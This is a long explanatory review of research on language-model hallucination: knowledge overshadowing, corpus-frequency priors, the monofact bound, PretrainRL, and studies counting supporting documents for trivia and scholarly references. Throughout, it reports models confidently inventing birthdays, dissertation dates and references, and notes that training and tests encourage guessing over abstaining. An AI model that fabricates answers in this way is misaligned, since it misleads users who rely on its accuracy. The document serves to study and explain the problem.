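To find evidence in ordinary text, Zhang and colleagues tested OLMo-7B, a model whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. When asked for outstanding male nurses, OLMo included a woman in its list. The researchers counted 112,177 mentions of the more common combination and 5,124 of the rarer one, or about 22:1. When asked for female AI scientists, it named Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The count in this case was 431 to 0, so the corpus may have lacked the information. The paper gives five such examples and no error rate, so it illustrates overshadowing but doesn't show how common it is.

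*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that hallucinations based on learned associations arise mainly on popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views, so asking only about famous subjects does not avoid them.

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a correction called CoDA, which needs no further training. It removes words from the prompt one at a time to find one that has too little influence on the answer, then favours answers that become more likely when that word is present. Suppose a model gives Florence a probability of 0.90 and Delft 0.10 for the Marlow vase, but 0.99 and 0.01 when the name is missing. Dividing the probabilities with the name by those without it gives 0.91 for Florence and 10 for Delft, so CoDA chooses Delft. On a set of overshadowed questions about dates, CoDA raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 chat model from 41.4% to 65.0%. But it considers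 only words with at least a hundredth of the top word's probability, so it cannot recover a right answer whose probability is far below that of the wrong one.

### Corpus frequency as a prior

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use probability theory to describe the same competition. In their account, a prompt contains cues, called keys, that can each lead to a task, such as recalling who is known for a theory. The model weighs each path from key to task to answer by its prior (its probability before any evidence), which here is how often the corpus contained that combination. A common path that leads to the wrong answer is called a shortcut.

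For example, a user may ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because people usually walk short distances, even though the car has to be at the car wash. Another prompt describes a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as answers. A model may choose Einstein because he appears so often with relativity in the training data.

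Their main theorem compares the two answers:

P(wrong)/P(right) ≳ (prior of shortcut/prior of correct path) × (P(wrong) on shortcut/P(right) on correct path)

The last factor compares how strongly each path favours its own answer. The theorem applies when the shortcut favours its answer at least as strongly as the correct path does, so if the corpus contains the shortcut 100 times as often, the wrong answer is at least about 100 times as likely.

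This result depends heavily on the assumption that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two paths. That assumption nearly guarantees the conclusion, since evidence that has no effect cannot outweigh a prior. A more informative extension in the paper's appendix lets the prompt multiply or divide the weight of any path by at most a factor B. The prompt can then shift the odds by at most B², so the shortcut is still favoured if the original imbalance is larger than that. If B is 5, the prompt can shift the odds up to 25-fold, so an imbalance of 100:1 leaves odds of at least 4:1 for the shortcut, a probability of at least 80%. If B is 10, the evidence could cancel the same imbalance. Hu and colleagues did not estimate B for any real model.

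### Similar scientists and everyday errands

To test the account, Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar careers. Each question gives a description that fits both people, then a fact that rules one out. For example, Einstein and Edward Witten both fit the description of a theoretical physicist and foreign member of the Royal Society, but the question adds that the person never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the answer is Witten. To check whether the model knew the deciding facts, the researchers asked it two yes-or-no questions in separate conversations, in this case whether each man had won the prize.

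| Model and reasoning setting | Wrong, all questions | Wrong, both facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 2.6% |

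In 36% to 80% of the errors, depending on the model and setting, the model had answered both factual checks correctly. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, there were no errors in six of the eight settings. Many of the errors therefore seem to occur because the model fails to recall or apply a fact it can supply when asked directly. The checks probably overstate what the models know, since a model that guessed would get both right a quarter of the time. Gemini's low error rates also warrant caution because Gemini helped to write the questions.

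Hu and colleagues did not measure corpus frequency, so these results do not show that it caused the errors. Their closest substitute was each scientist's fame, scored by the page views, length and external links of the person's Wikipedia article. All eight settings made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what a frequency effect would predict. For GPT-5.2 on high, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the rest. The researchers conclude that the shortcut must be a particular association, such as one between a person and an award, rather than a general preference for famous names.

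Missing knowledge could explain part of this pattern. The deciding fact rules out the wrong candidate, and a model is more likely to know that fact if the candidate is famous. In every setting, when a model got only one of the two checks right, it made errors more often if the fact it missed was the one about the wrong candidate.

A second test used 500 everyday choices like the car wash question. In one of them, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it. Gemini chose wrongly on 3.6% of the questions, GPT-5.2 on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek on 36.4%. Missing facts are an unlikely cause, because the prompts contained the information needed. But the errors could come from faulty reasoning as easily as from the influence of a common phrase.

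### Making room for the rare fact

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, attribute factual hallucination to models assigning low probability to true statements and high probability to false ones. If Brand A's red shoes appear in a corpus 1,000 times as often as Brand B's blue ones, a model may learn that shoes are red, regardless of brand. They tried to correct this imbalance inside the model by lowering the probability of the false answer and raising that of the true one.

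When a model is confidently wrong, the right answer tends to rank much lower among its candidates if the fact is obscure. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined such errors and found that, for well-known facts, the first token of the right answer was among the model's five most likely tokens more than half the time. For obscure facts, that token's median rank was between 16 and 42, and over 34% of the right answers were outside the top 100. Making a few false answers less likely might therefore be enough to correct errors about well-known facts, but probably not errors about obscure ones.

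The first step in PretrainRL is to find the false answers. Liu and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at once, to generate each model's most likely answers to the questions in a dataset. For each type of question, such as "Who was the composer of...?", they collected the 20 answers that the model produced most often. They then paired each question's correct answer with five answers chosen at random from that list.

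The training combines two objectives. The first, direct preference optimisation (DPO), widens the gap between the probabilities of the correct and false answers, compared with a frozen copy of the original model. DPO can do this by making the false answer less probable without making the correct one more probable, so the researchers added a second objective, the ordinary next-word penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. They tested the combination on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure subjects.

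| Accuracy on PopQA | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.1% | 16.3% | 23.7% |
| DPO only | 9.7% | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| Next-word training only | 30.0% | 38.5% | 13.4% |
| Both (PretrainRL) | 37.7% | 48.6% | 50.2% |

Training the models to avoid false answers helped only when combined with teaching them the true ones. For both Qwen models, next-word training alone, which amounts to adding more copies of the rare facts to the corpus, produced about two thirds of the improvement. Llama's accuracy fell with either objective alone but more than doubled with both. The larger Qwen3-14B improved most, from 19.4% to 63.4%.

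Despite the name PretrainRL, the researchers continued training released base models rather than pretraining one from scratch, so the models' original corpora had already shaped their errors. They trained on about 13,000 PopQA questions and tested on 12,518 from the same dataset, and the paper describes no separate set of unseen questions. The gains may therefore mainly reflect memorised answers rather than a general reduction in overshadowing. After the training, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 71.8% to 66.1% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and from 83.6% to 81.0% on school mathematics, although it rose on a harder mathematics test.

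Liu and colleagues reject training models to say "I don't know" because they think it conceals hallucinations, and they did not measure abstention. Even after PretrainRL, Qwen3-8B failed to correctly answer more than half of the PopQA questions, and it matters a great deal to users whether the model abstains on those questions or names a popular alternative.

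## Birthdays: the error rate set by facts seen only once

Overshadowing requires a popular fact that can take the place of a rarer one. In a 2025 preprint by the computer scientist Adam Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, with no obvious popular date that could have replaced the right one. The different answers suggest that the model had no date to recall and produced a plausible one each time. The researchers got similar results when they asked three chatbots about Kalai's doctoral dissertation. It dates from 2001, but ChatGPT dated it to 2002, DeepSeek to 2005 and Llama to 2007. All three also got the title wrong.

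Models rarely make such mistakes about Albert Einstein, whose birthday appears many times in any large corpus. For less famous people, the error rate should depend on how many birthdays are missing from the corpus. Kalai and Vempala estimated this using the proportion of facts that appear exactly once in a corpus. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate roughly equal to that proportion or higher.

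### Arbitrary and systematic facts

Birthdays are arbitrary facts. No rule lets a model infer one person's birthday from other people's, even if it has stored a million of them. Systematic facts do follow from rules. A model that has learned to compare numbers can tell that 17 is less than 252,395, even if nobody has ever written that down. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about systematic facts. If a model gets one wrong, the likely cause is faulty reasoning.

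Many facts can be inferred, at least partly, from other facts. A twin's birthday follows from the other twin's, and a surname is a clue to a birthplace, as it was for the glassmaker Solvander. Kalai and Vempala mention people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day. A model that learns such habits can guess well about meals that no document describes, so it may hallucinate less. Their theory is about facts that can't be inferred from such patterns.

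### The Good–Turing estimate

The missing mass is the probability that the next fact drawn from the same source has not been seen before. Nobody can count unseen facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate their total probability, and the statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

Suppose a sample of ten statements contains fact A four times, fact B three times, and facts C, D and E once each. If one statement is hidden, the other nine still contain its fact unless that fact is C, D or E. This exception covers three of the ten statements, so a reasonable estimate is that the next statement has a 3/10 chance of containing a new fact. The monofact rate is also 3/10, because it is the same calculation: the number of monofacts (facts that appear only once) divided by the number of fact statements.

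The monofact rate is a share of all training examples, not of distinct facts. Three of the five distinct facts in the sample are monofacts, which is 60%, but the monofact rate is 30%. The gap can be far wider in a real corpus. If a corpus gives 200 people's birthdays once each and another 800 people's birthdays 50 times each, a fifth of the birthdays are monofacts, but the monofact rate is 200/40,200, or 0.5%. The preprint's introduction blurs this distinction with the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Under the preprint's formal definition, the first 20% has to be a share of the training examples.

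The number of monofacts indicates how many other facts are missing from the sample, and the monofacts are not necessarily the facts that the model gets wrong. The estimate would be the same even if the model memorised C, D and E perfectly. Deleting C, D and E from the corpus would reduce the monofact rate to zero, but the model would then lack those three facts as well.

### Kalai and Vempala's bound

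The bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number that the user of the formula chooses:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/N)

The hallucination rate here is the fraction of the model's unprompted output that is false. N is the number of training documents, and m is defined so that false statements outnumber true ones by at least e^m to one. To calculate miscalibration, one groups statements to which the model gives similar probabilities, then compares how often the model and the source generate statements from each group.

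As an example, take 100,000 posts about people's lunches, with δ set at 0.05.

| Term | Assumed situation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Monofact rate | 20,000 of the posts state a fact that no other post does | 0.200 |
| Miscalibration | The model is slightly miscalibrated | −0.030 |
| 3e^(−m)/δ | A million false statements are possible for each true one | −0.00006 |
| √(6 ln(6/δ)/N) | N is 100,000 | −0.017 |
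| Minimum hallucination rate | | 0.153 |

At least 15% of the lunches this model describes must be false. The last term allows for chance variation in the sample. It is about 0.17 when N is 1,000 and 0.017 when N is 100,000, so 1,000 posts with a monofact rate of 15% would not establish any minimum.

The term with m is negligible for lunches because there are so many possible combinations of person, meal, place and day. For birthdays, there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the term is 3/(0.05 × 364), or 0.16. The original bound is therefore much weaker for birthdays than for lunches.

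The bound holds because a calibrated model gives unseen statements a total probability close to the missing mass, which is the probability the source gives them. The model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. Putting all of it on one unseen statement doesn't help, since any particular one is almost certainly false.

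### What the bound assumes

The proof relies on four assumptions:

- Each document contains at most one fact.
- The documents are independent samples from a source that never changes, and they contain no falsehoods.
- False statements greatly outnumber true ones.
- After training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability of appearing in the source. Kalai and Vempala call this regularity.

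Assuming an error-free corpus is unrealistic, but it strengthens the result, because errors would give the model more falsehoods to repeat. The limit of one fact per document is more doubtful. Kalai and Vempala concede that real documents, which contain many facts, might make models hallucinate less than the bound implies.

Regularity is the most demanding assumption, and birthdays violate it. Once a model has read that someone was born on 2 May, it can rule out the other 364 dates for that person. A looser version of the bound allows an unseen statement to be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one, and multiplies the third term by r. If the corpus covers half of the population, r is about 2 for birthdays and the term doubles to 0.33, so a monofact rate below a third would no longer imply any minimum hallucination rate.

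The bound applies separately to each type of fact. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about lunches state a fact that appears nowhere else. If so, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it describes. Publications are usually mentioned more than once because authors advertise them. Even an uncited paper tends to appear on its author's CV, on a university website and in several indexes. The monofact rate for publications should therefore be low, and the references that chatbots invent must have another cause, such as the model's limited capacity.

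Kalai and Vempala show that a better proof could not raise the minimum by much, because a crude model already comes close to it. Given the ten statements above, this model would repeat a known fact 70% of the time, choosing A, B, C, D and E equally often, and would pick an unseen statement at random the other 30%. Its hallucination rate is at most 30%, and it is nearly calibrated. It generates C as often as A, even though A was four times as common, which shows how little calibration requires. Miao and Kearns (2025) test the relationship experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*.

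### From generating statements to judging them

The bound leaves out prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues included both by comparing the task of generating valid statements with that of judging whether a given statement is valid. They proved that a model that would be bad at judging validity must also generate errors.

The judge faces a test in which half of the items are valid statements from the source and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. If E is the number of possible errors, the judge accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/E and rejects it otherwise. With V as the number of valid statements, the result is:

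error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − miscalibration

Miscalibration has a simpler meaning here, which is the difference between the share of the model's output that the judge accepts and the share of the source text that the judge accepts.

If the judge wrongly accepts a tenth of all possible errors, those errors must make up more than a tenth of what the model generates, because each has a probability above 1/E. The judge can also wrongly reject valid statements. If it rejects 30% of the source text, then about 30% of a calibrated model's output must also fall below the threshold. Valid statements below the threshold can make up very little of the model's output, at most V/E, because there are only V valid statements and each of those below the threshold has a probability of no more than 1/E. The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors. Adding the two parts gives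 the inequality, with a factor of 2 because each kind of item makes up half of the test.

When asked for the birthday of a person the corpus never mentions, a calibrated model that always answers can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the correct ones. Correct dates make up half of the judge's cases, so its misclassification rate is 50%. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

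A model can make these errors even if its training corpus contains no falsehoods. It has to infer from valid examples what else is valid. It can do this for spelling, which follows patterns, just as someone who has read enough correct English can tell that "Greatings" is a mistake without seeing it marked as one. Birthdays have no such pattern, so correct examples don't help the model recognise false ones.

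The same inequality also applies to errors not caused by missing facts. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence with "He". If the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", and both sentences are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. More training text would not fix this, but a model that uses the whole sentence would. Kalai and colleagues put miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in this category, because DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, counts them reliably.

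For arbitrary facts, they used the comparison to prove a new version of the monofact bound, which holds with 99% probability:

error rate ≥ monofact rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

E is now the number of possible wrong answers to the question that has the fewest. For birthdays, 2/E is about 0.005, far below the earlier 0.16. But the term for sampling luck is larger than before, at 0.33 for 100,000 training examples, 0.12 for a million and 0.04 for ten million. The theorem therefore guarantees little unless there are a great many training examples.

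The formula also assumes that users ask about each person's birthday in proportion to how often it appears in the training data. People who look up distant relatives or minor officials probably ask about obscure birthdays more often than this, so they should expect more errors than the formula suggests.

### Models that escape the bound

In the abstract of their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues write that facts without repeated support in the training data "yield unavoidable errors". The errors are unavoidable only for calibrated models. The preprint describes a program that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers and never hallucinates. It answers questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and calculations such as 3 + 8, and it responds "I don't know" to everything else.

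The formulas allow for such programs through the miscalibration term. If 95% of the dialogues in the training data contain an answer and 5% an abstention, a model that always abstains has a miscalibration of 0.95, which cancels the rest of the bound. The same term covers a model that only repeats its corpus. In the example of the ten statements, that model would never generate a new fact, although about 30% of what the source produces next would be new, so its miscalibration would be about 0.3. Pretraining rewards predicting text well, and both models do it poorly.

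A useful chatbot could still avoid hallucinating in the same way, by rewording facts it has learned, working out systematic ones, and declining to answer when asked for an arbitrary fact it lacks. Kalai and colleagues note in OpenAI's summary of the work that accuracy can never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. A model can decline those questions too, but in practice both pretraining and most tests encourage guessing.

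Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination merely by giving up calibration. They define the innovation rate as the probability that a model generates a statement absent from its training data. If K is the largest possible number of true statements and U the number of unseen ones, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δU))

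With a million true statements, a billion unseen ones and δ at 0.05, the factor in brackets is 0.98. At least 98% of the new statements the model generates are then false, regardless of how well it is calibrated. Giving up calibration helps only if the model also makes fewer new statements.

Das and Srivastava conclude that more training data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that innovates. But more data can make a calibrated model innovate less, because fewer facts remain unseen. The proof also assumes that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, an obstacle that Das and Srivastava suggest feedback on a model's answers could remove. They tested the link between innovation and hallucination on simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and the two rates rose and fell together. However, they counted a new output as a hallucination if a human or another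 language model did not accept it as a review. This measures whether the text reads like a review, so the result is weak evidence about factual errors.

### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot calculate, provides a separate argument that hallucination is inevitable. In 2024, Xu and colleagues used it to prove that language models will hallucinate on infinitely many prompts, whatever their design or training data. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the proof but argue that it cannot explain the errors people meet in practice.

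Infinitely many prompts can have a very small total probability. In an endless list of prompts, for example, the first might have a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. A model that answers the first 20 correctly and fails on all the others is wrong on infinitely many prompts, but a user will see an error only about once in a million prompts.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable algorithm can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, given enough training data. The proof assumes that every answer in the data is correct and that the questions come from the same distribution as those users will ask. The algorithm is a rote memoriser that stores every question with its answer and returns a blank for any other question. It works because, with enough data, it will have stored nearly every question users are likely to ask.

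Suzuki and colleagues' formula requires more than 10^30 training examples to cover questions of up to 20 characters (about the length of "When was Kalai born") in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. They acknowledge that the number can be huge. They assume nothing about how language works, and regularities in real language would reduce the requirement. They achieve their aim of showing that when hallucinations cause problems, the fault lies with the data or the algorithm.

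They set Kalai and Vempala's result aside because they misread it as concerning training data whose distribution differs from that of the real world. Kalai and Vempala use the same source for both, and the hallucinations arise because a finite sample of it is incomplete. The two results are compatible, because as a corpus grows to include nearly every fact that its source contains, the monofact rate approaches zero, and so does the minimum hallucination rate.

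It is unclear whether any corpus comes close to that point. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of the distinct entities appears exactly once, even as the dataset grows. The monofact rate can still fall, because it divides the number of facts seen once by the total number of statements, but web text keeps adding people, meetings and lunches that no earlier document mentioned. For facts like these, training a model to abstain looks far more achievable than including every fact in its training data.

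### Monofacts and scientific discovery

A true statement that is absent from the training data may be a discovery. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model could almost never find one, because it would have no way to tell unseen truths from the many more unseen falsehoods. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, a Johns Hopkins University study, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that science offers more guidance than those assumptions allow. The rules of chemistry, for example, make some untested compounds more plausible than others.

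They therefore add a "frontier" of candidate statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. If each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model that explores the frontier will make, on average, one discovery for each hallucination. At 20%, it will average one discovery for every four hallucinations. Under their assumptions, the monofact rate helps to set both lower and upper bounds on discoveries.

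To test this, they fine-tuned two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 12B, to propose chemical formulas. Each question gave a material's elements, several of its properties and its crystal geometry, with the atoms' identities removed. The training examples came from the November 2024 version of a materials database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. A monofact in this experiment was a combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that occurred in only one training example. The researchers built training sets of equal size with monofact rates from 0 to 1.

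When GPT-OSS-20B had 16 attempts at each material, it found the right formula for 21.3% of materials at a monofact rate of 0, 22.5% at 0.5 and 27.8% at 1, so most of the gain came above 0.5. The models also made more discoveries at higher monofact rates in a second task, which was to find the single edit to a stretch of DNA that would change its activity in three cell types by specified amounts.

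Hallucinations could increase too. On unused materials from the 2024 version of the database, GPT-OSS-20B produced more discoveries and more wrong formulas as the monofact rate rose. On the newer materials, almost everything it proposed was new at every monofact rate, and a higher rate turned some wrong proposals into right ones. The researchers counted only the formula in the database as correct, so some of the "wrong" proposals may have been workable materials. Removing rare examples from such a training set to reduce hallucination would probably reduce discoveries as well.

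These were fine-tuning sets of 4,000 to 20,000 examples, so the results may not carry over to pretraining. The definition of a monofact is also loose, since two different compounds of iron and oxygen count as a repetition even though they are separate facts. A higher monofact rate might simply mean a more varied training set, so the researchers kept the number of element combinations at 5,000 in sets of 10,000 examples. Discoveries still increased as they raised the monofact rate from 0 to 0.4, but the sets also became more uneven. At a rate of 0, every combination had two examples, whereas at 0.4, 4,000 combinations had one example and the other 1,000 had six. Those well-covered combinations may partly explain the improvement.

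When the researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on the same examples three or five times in the final stage, the number of discoveries no longer rose with the monofact rate. The extra passes helped at low monofact rates, but a single pass worked best at high rates, where repetition had increased miscalibration the most.

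## Trivia questions and scholarly references: counting the supporting documents

The monofact bound concerns facts that appear only once in a corpus. It doesn't establish how many times a fact must appear before a model reliably gets it right. Researchers can study this by counting the documents that support each fact in a public training corpus, then testing a model trained on that corpus. When the corpus is secret, they have to count something else, such as the number of scholarly papers on a topic.

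### The long tail in real corpora

A few subjects take up much of any large corpus. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training corpus of the model OLMo-2-13B. A few, including the United States and France, appeared very often, and the vast majority appeared far less. The counts followed Zipf's law, under which frequency falls as a power of rank. Smith and colleagues estimated the exponent at 1.23 for the concepts in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. With that exponent, the tenth most common concept is about a 17th as frequent as the first, and the hundredth about a 290th.

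The long tail consists of the many facts that each appear rarely. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the people, places and other entities in English Wikipedia alone, and found about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities.

In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) list rare diseases and the procedural rules of lower courts among long-tail subjects. They explain that such subjects have little influence in training because a fact's average effect on the model's parameters is proportional to its share of the corpus. Updates from more common text can also overwrite what the model learned about a rare fact before that fact appears again.

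### Dante and Florence

Searching a corpus for every sentence that says where Dante was born is impractical, because writers can word the fact in so many ways. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) instead counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence for the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?"

The researchers first ran an entity linker, a program that identifies the person, place or thing a name refers to, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same man. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora took about three weeks on 128 processor cores. They then identified the entities in two sets of questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. If a question mentioned several entities, they chose the one that most often appeared in the same document as the answer.

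To check the method, Kandpal and colleagues took 300 TriviaQA questions and read one counted document for each. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant but not enough. For example, a document might name the architect of the Chrysler Building without mentioning that it was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. They combine the two groups and report about 60% precision. At the 33% rate, a count of 30 documents would include about ten with enough information to answer the question.

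Counts can also miss documents. Gottesman and colleagues point out that a search for "Buffalo Bills" misses text that calls the football team "the Bills" or "the team", and that adding "Buffalo" to the search brings in documents about the city. They used a second program to work out which entities pronouns and descriptions referred to. Their method kept precision above 97%, while the precision of string searches fell as low as 27%.

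Missed pronouns matter less when counting whole documents, because a biography of Dante that says "he was born in Florence" will nearly always name him somewhere. They matter more in *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), which counts a fact only when both entities appear in the same sentence. That rule excludes many chance pairings but would miss "he was born in Florence".

Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question with a count of zero because they thought a zero probably reflected a linking error. Their results therefore cover rare facts but not facts that are absent from the training data.

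### From ten documents to ten thousand

The main tests used two model families, BLOOM (560 million to 176 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (125 million to 20 billion), whose training corpora the researchers had processed. Each prompt contained four worked examples and then a closed-book question, which the model had to answer from training alone.

On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model's accuracy rose from 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents in the corpus to above 55% on those with about 10,000, an average gain of about 10 points for each tenfold increase. Having many relevant documents was not enough for a small model, however. On questions with more than 100,000, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

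These figures measure accuracy rather than hallucination. All the worked examples had answers, so the models probably guessed when they didn't know, but the researchers did not count abstentions. They also required an exact match with an accepted answer, so they would have marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording.

Famous people appear in more documents of every kind, so fame alone might explain the trend. Counting documents that mentioned only the question's entity, or only the answer's, did predict accuracy across all the questions. But when Kandpal and colleagues looked only at questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count predicted accuracy. Many mentions of Dante, for example, don't ensure that a model learns where he was born.

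*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models. Li compared questions about the names of institutions, bridges and places with questions about when they were founded or opened. Models got 30% of the names and 26% of the years right for obscure subjects, and 73% and 47% for prominent ones. Li's explanation is that thousands of documents may name a famous bridge, but only a few of them give the year it opened.

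Results from Gottesman and colleagues suggest that the number of relevant documents can matter more than the size of the corpus. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on Wikipedia alone, using at most 4.7% as much text as developers had used for models of similar size. On PopQA questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, their models reached 66% accuracy, compared with 67% for Pythia-1.4B and 66% for OLMo-1B. On the whole of PopQA, which includes obscure subjects, their models scored 7.4%, Pythia-1.4B 8.7% and OLMo-1B 10.4%. Wikipedia is an unusually good source for such questions, so models trained on a small sample of ordinary web text would probably have scored lower.

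### Are rare questions just harder?

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about obscure subjects are difficult for reasons unrelated to the corpus. They took five people's answers to each question in a set from Natural Questions and scored each person against the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the trend in the models. The researchers suggest that this is because questions about obscure subjects tend to be simpler and the Wikipedia articles about them are shorter.

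The people could read the relevant article, so their results show that rare questions are easy to answer from a text, not that people know the answers. When the researchers also gave GPT-Neo models a 300-word Wikipedia passage containing each answer, the models showed roughly the same trend as the people, with higher accuracy on rare questions. The models could understand the questions and find the answers, so their earlier failures must have come mainly from lacking the facts.

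To test cause and effect, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the C4 corpus. They then chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted all the relevant documents, and trained a second model on what was left. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those with few, because the first model had already done badly on them.

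The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The researchers tried to allow for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had removed, but that does not separate the effect of losing relevant text from the effect of less training. A third model, trained on C4 with a random 30% removed, would have separated the two. Still, the drop on well-documented questions was much larger than the overall decline, so most of that drop probably came from the missing documents.

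### More text, more parameters or a search engine

Adding more web text may not help much with rare facts, because the same facts tend to be rare in different corpora. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of their five corpora. The rankings were similar, even though different teams had collected the corpora in different ways. The rank correlations between corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order.

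Training on five times as much similar text would provide about five times as many documents supporting each fact. At 10 points for each tenfold increase in documents, accuracy would rise by about 7 points, a gain that Kandpal and colleagues consider small. The correlations do not show what would happen if developers added text chosen to cover neglected subjects.

The second option was to use larger models. For questions in Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of BLOOM models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of their size. If that trend continued, matching human accuracy would take one quadrillion (10^15) parameters according to the paper's introduction, or more than a quintillion (10^18) according to its section on scaling. The largest BLOOM model had 176 billion, so even the lower estimate extends the trend to a model about 5,700 times larger.

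That forecast is now mainly of historical interest. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Given the original text leading up to each fact, Gemini 3 Pro could supply 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without written reasoning, it correctly answered ordinary questions about 63.3% of the obscure facts and 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning raised those scores by about 20 and 11 percentage points respectively. Google does not disclose the model's size, but nobody is known to have built a model with close to a quadrillion parameters.

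Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main problem with rare facts is now recall rather than storage. If so, Kandpal's curve would need a different reading, because a wrong answer about a rare fact would no longer imply that the model had failed to learn it. But a fact on even an unpopular Wikipedia page may well appear in more than 100 documents.

The link between model size and factual accuracy has persisted. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, Li found that each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points on a set of questions of varying obscurity, but only about 2 points on the most obscure ones. The smaller gain is partly a result of the test's design, since Li sorted the questions by which models could answer them, and the hardest group was meant to contain those that even Gemini 3.1 Pro got wrong.

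Kandpal and colleagues had the most success with retrieval, which supplies the model with documents from a search. They used BM25, a standard method of ranking text by keywords, to add three Wikipedia passages to each prompt. Accuracy rose at every document count, especially for rare facts. The search was slightly less successful on subjects with few documents, but a single good passage could help the model as much as a great many training documents.

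### Ten references on each of 24 topics

Kandpal's curves show the effects of document count and model size separately. In *Predictable Confabulations*, published in May 2026, Smith and colleagues combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and received 8,913. The topics came in groups that ran from broad to narrow, such as education (5.9 million works in OpenAlex), girls' education (72,000), school dropout (19,000) and school dropout prevention in rural areas (32).

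A service called SourceVerify compared each reference with several databases. Each field scored +1 if it matched and −1 if it was contradicted. The title and identifier (such as a DOI) had weights of 0.25 each, the authors 0.20, and the year and venue 0.15 each. If a model gives the right title, authors and venue but the wrong year, and no identifier, the score is (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15)/0.75, or 0.60, where 0.75 is the total weight of the fields given. The researchers multiplied this score by 1 if the paper was relevant to the topic, 0.5 if partly relevant and 0 if irrelevant, to get the reference's quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

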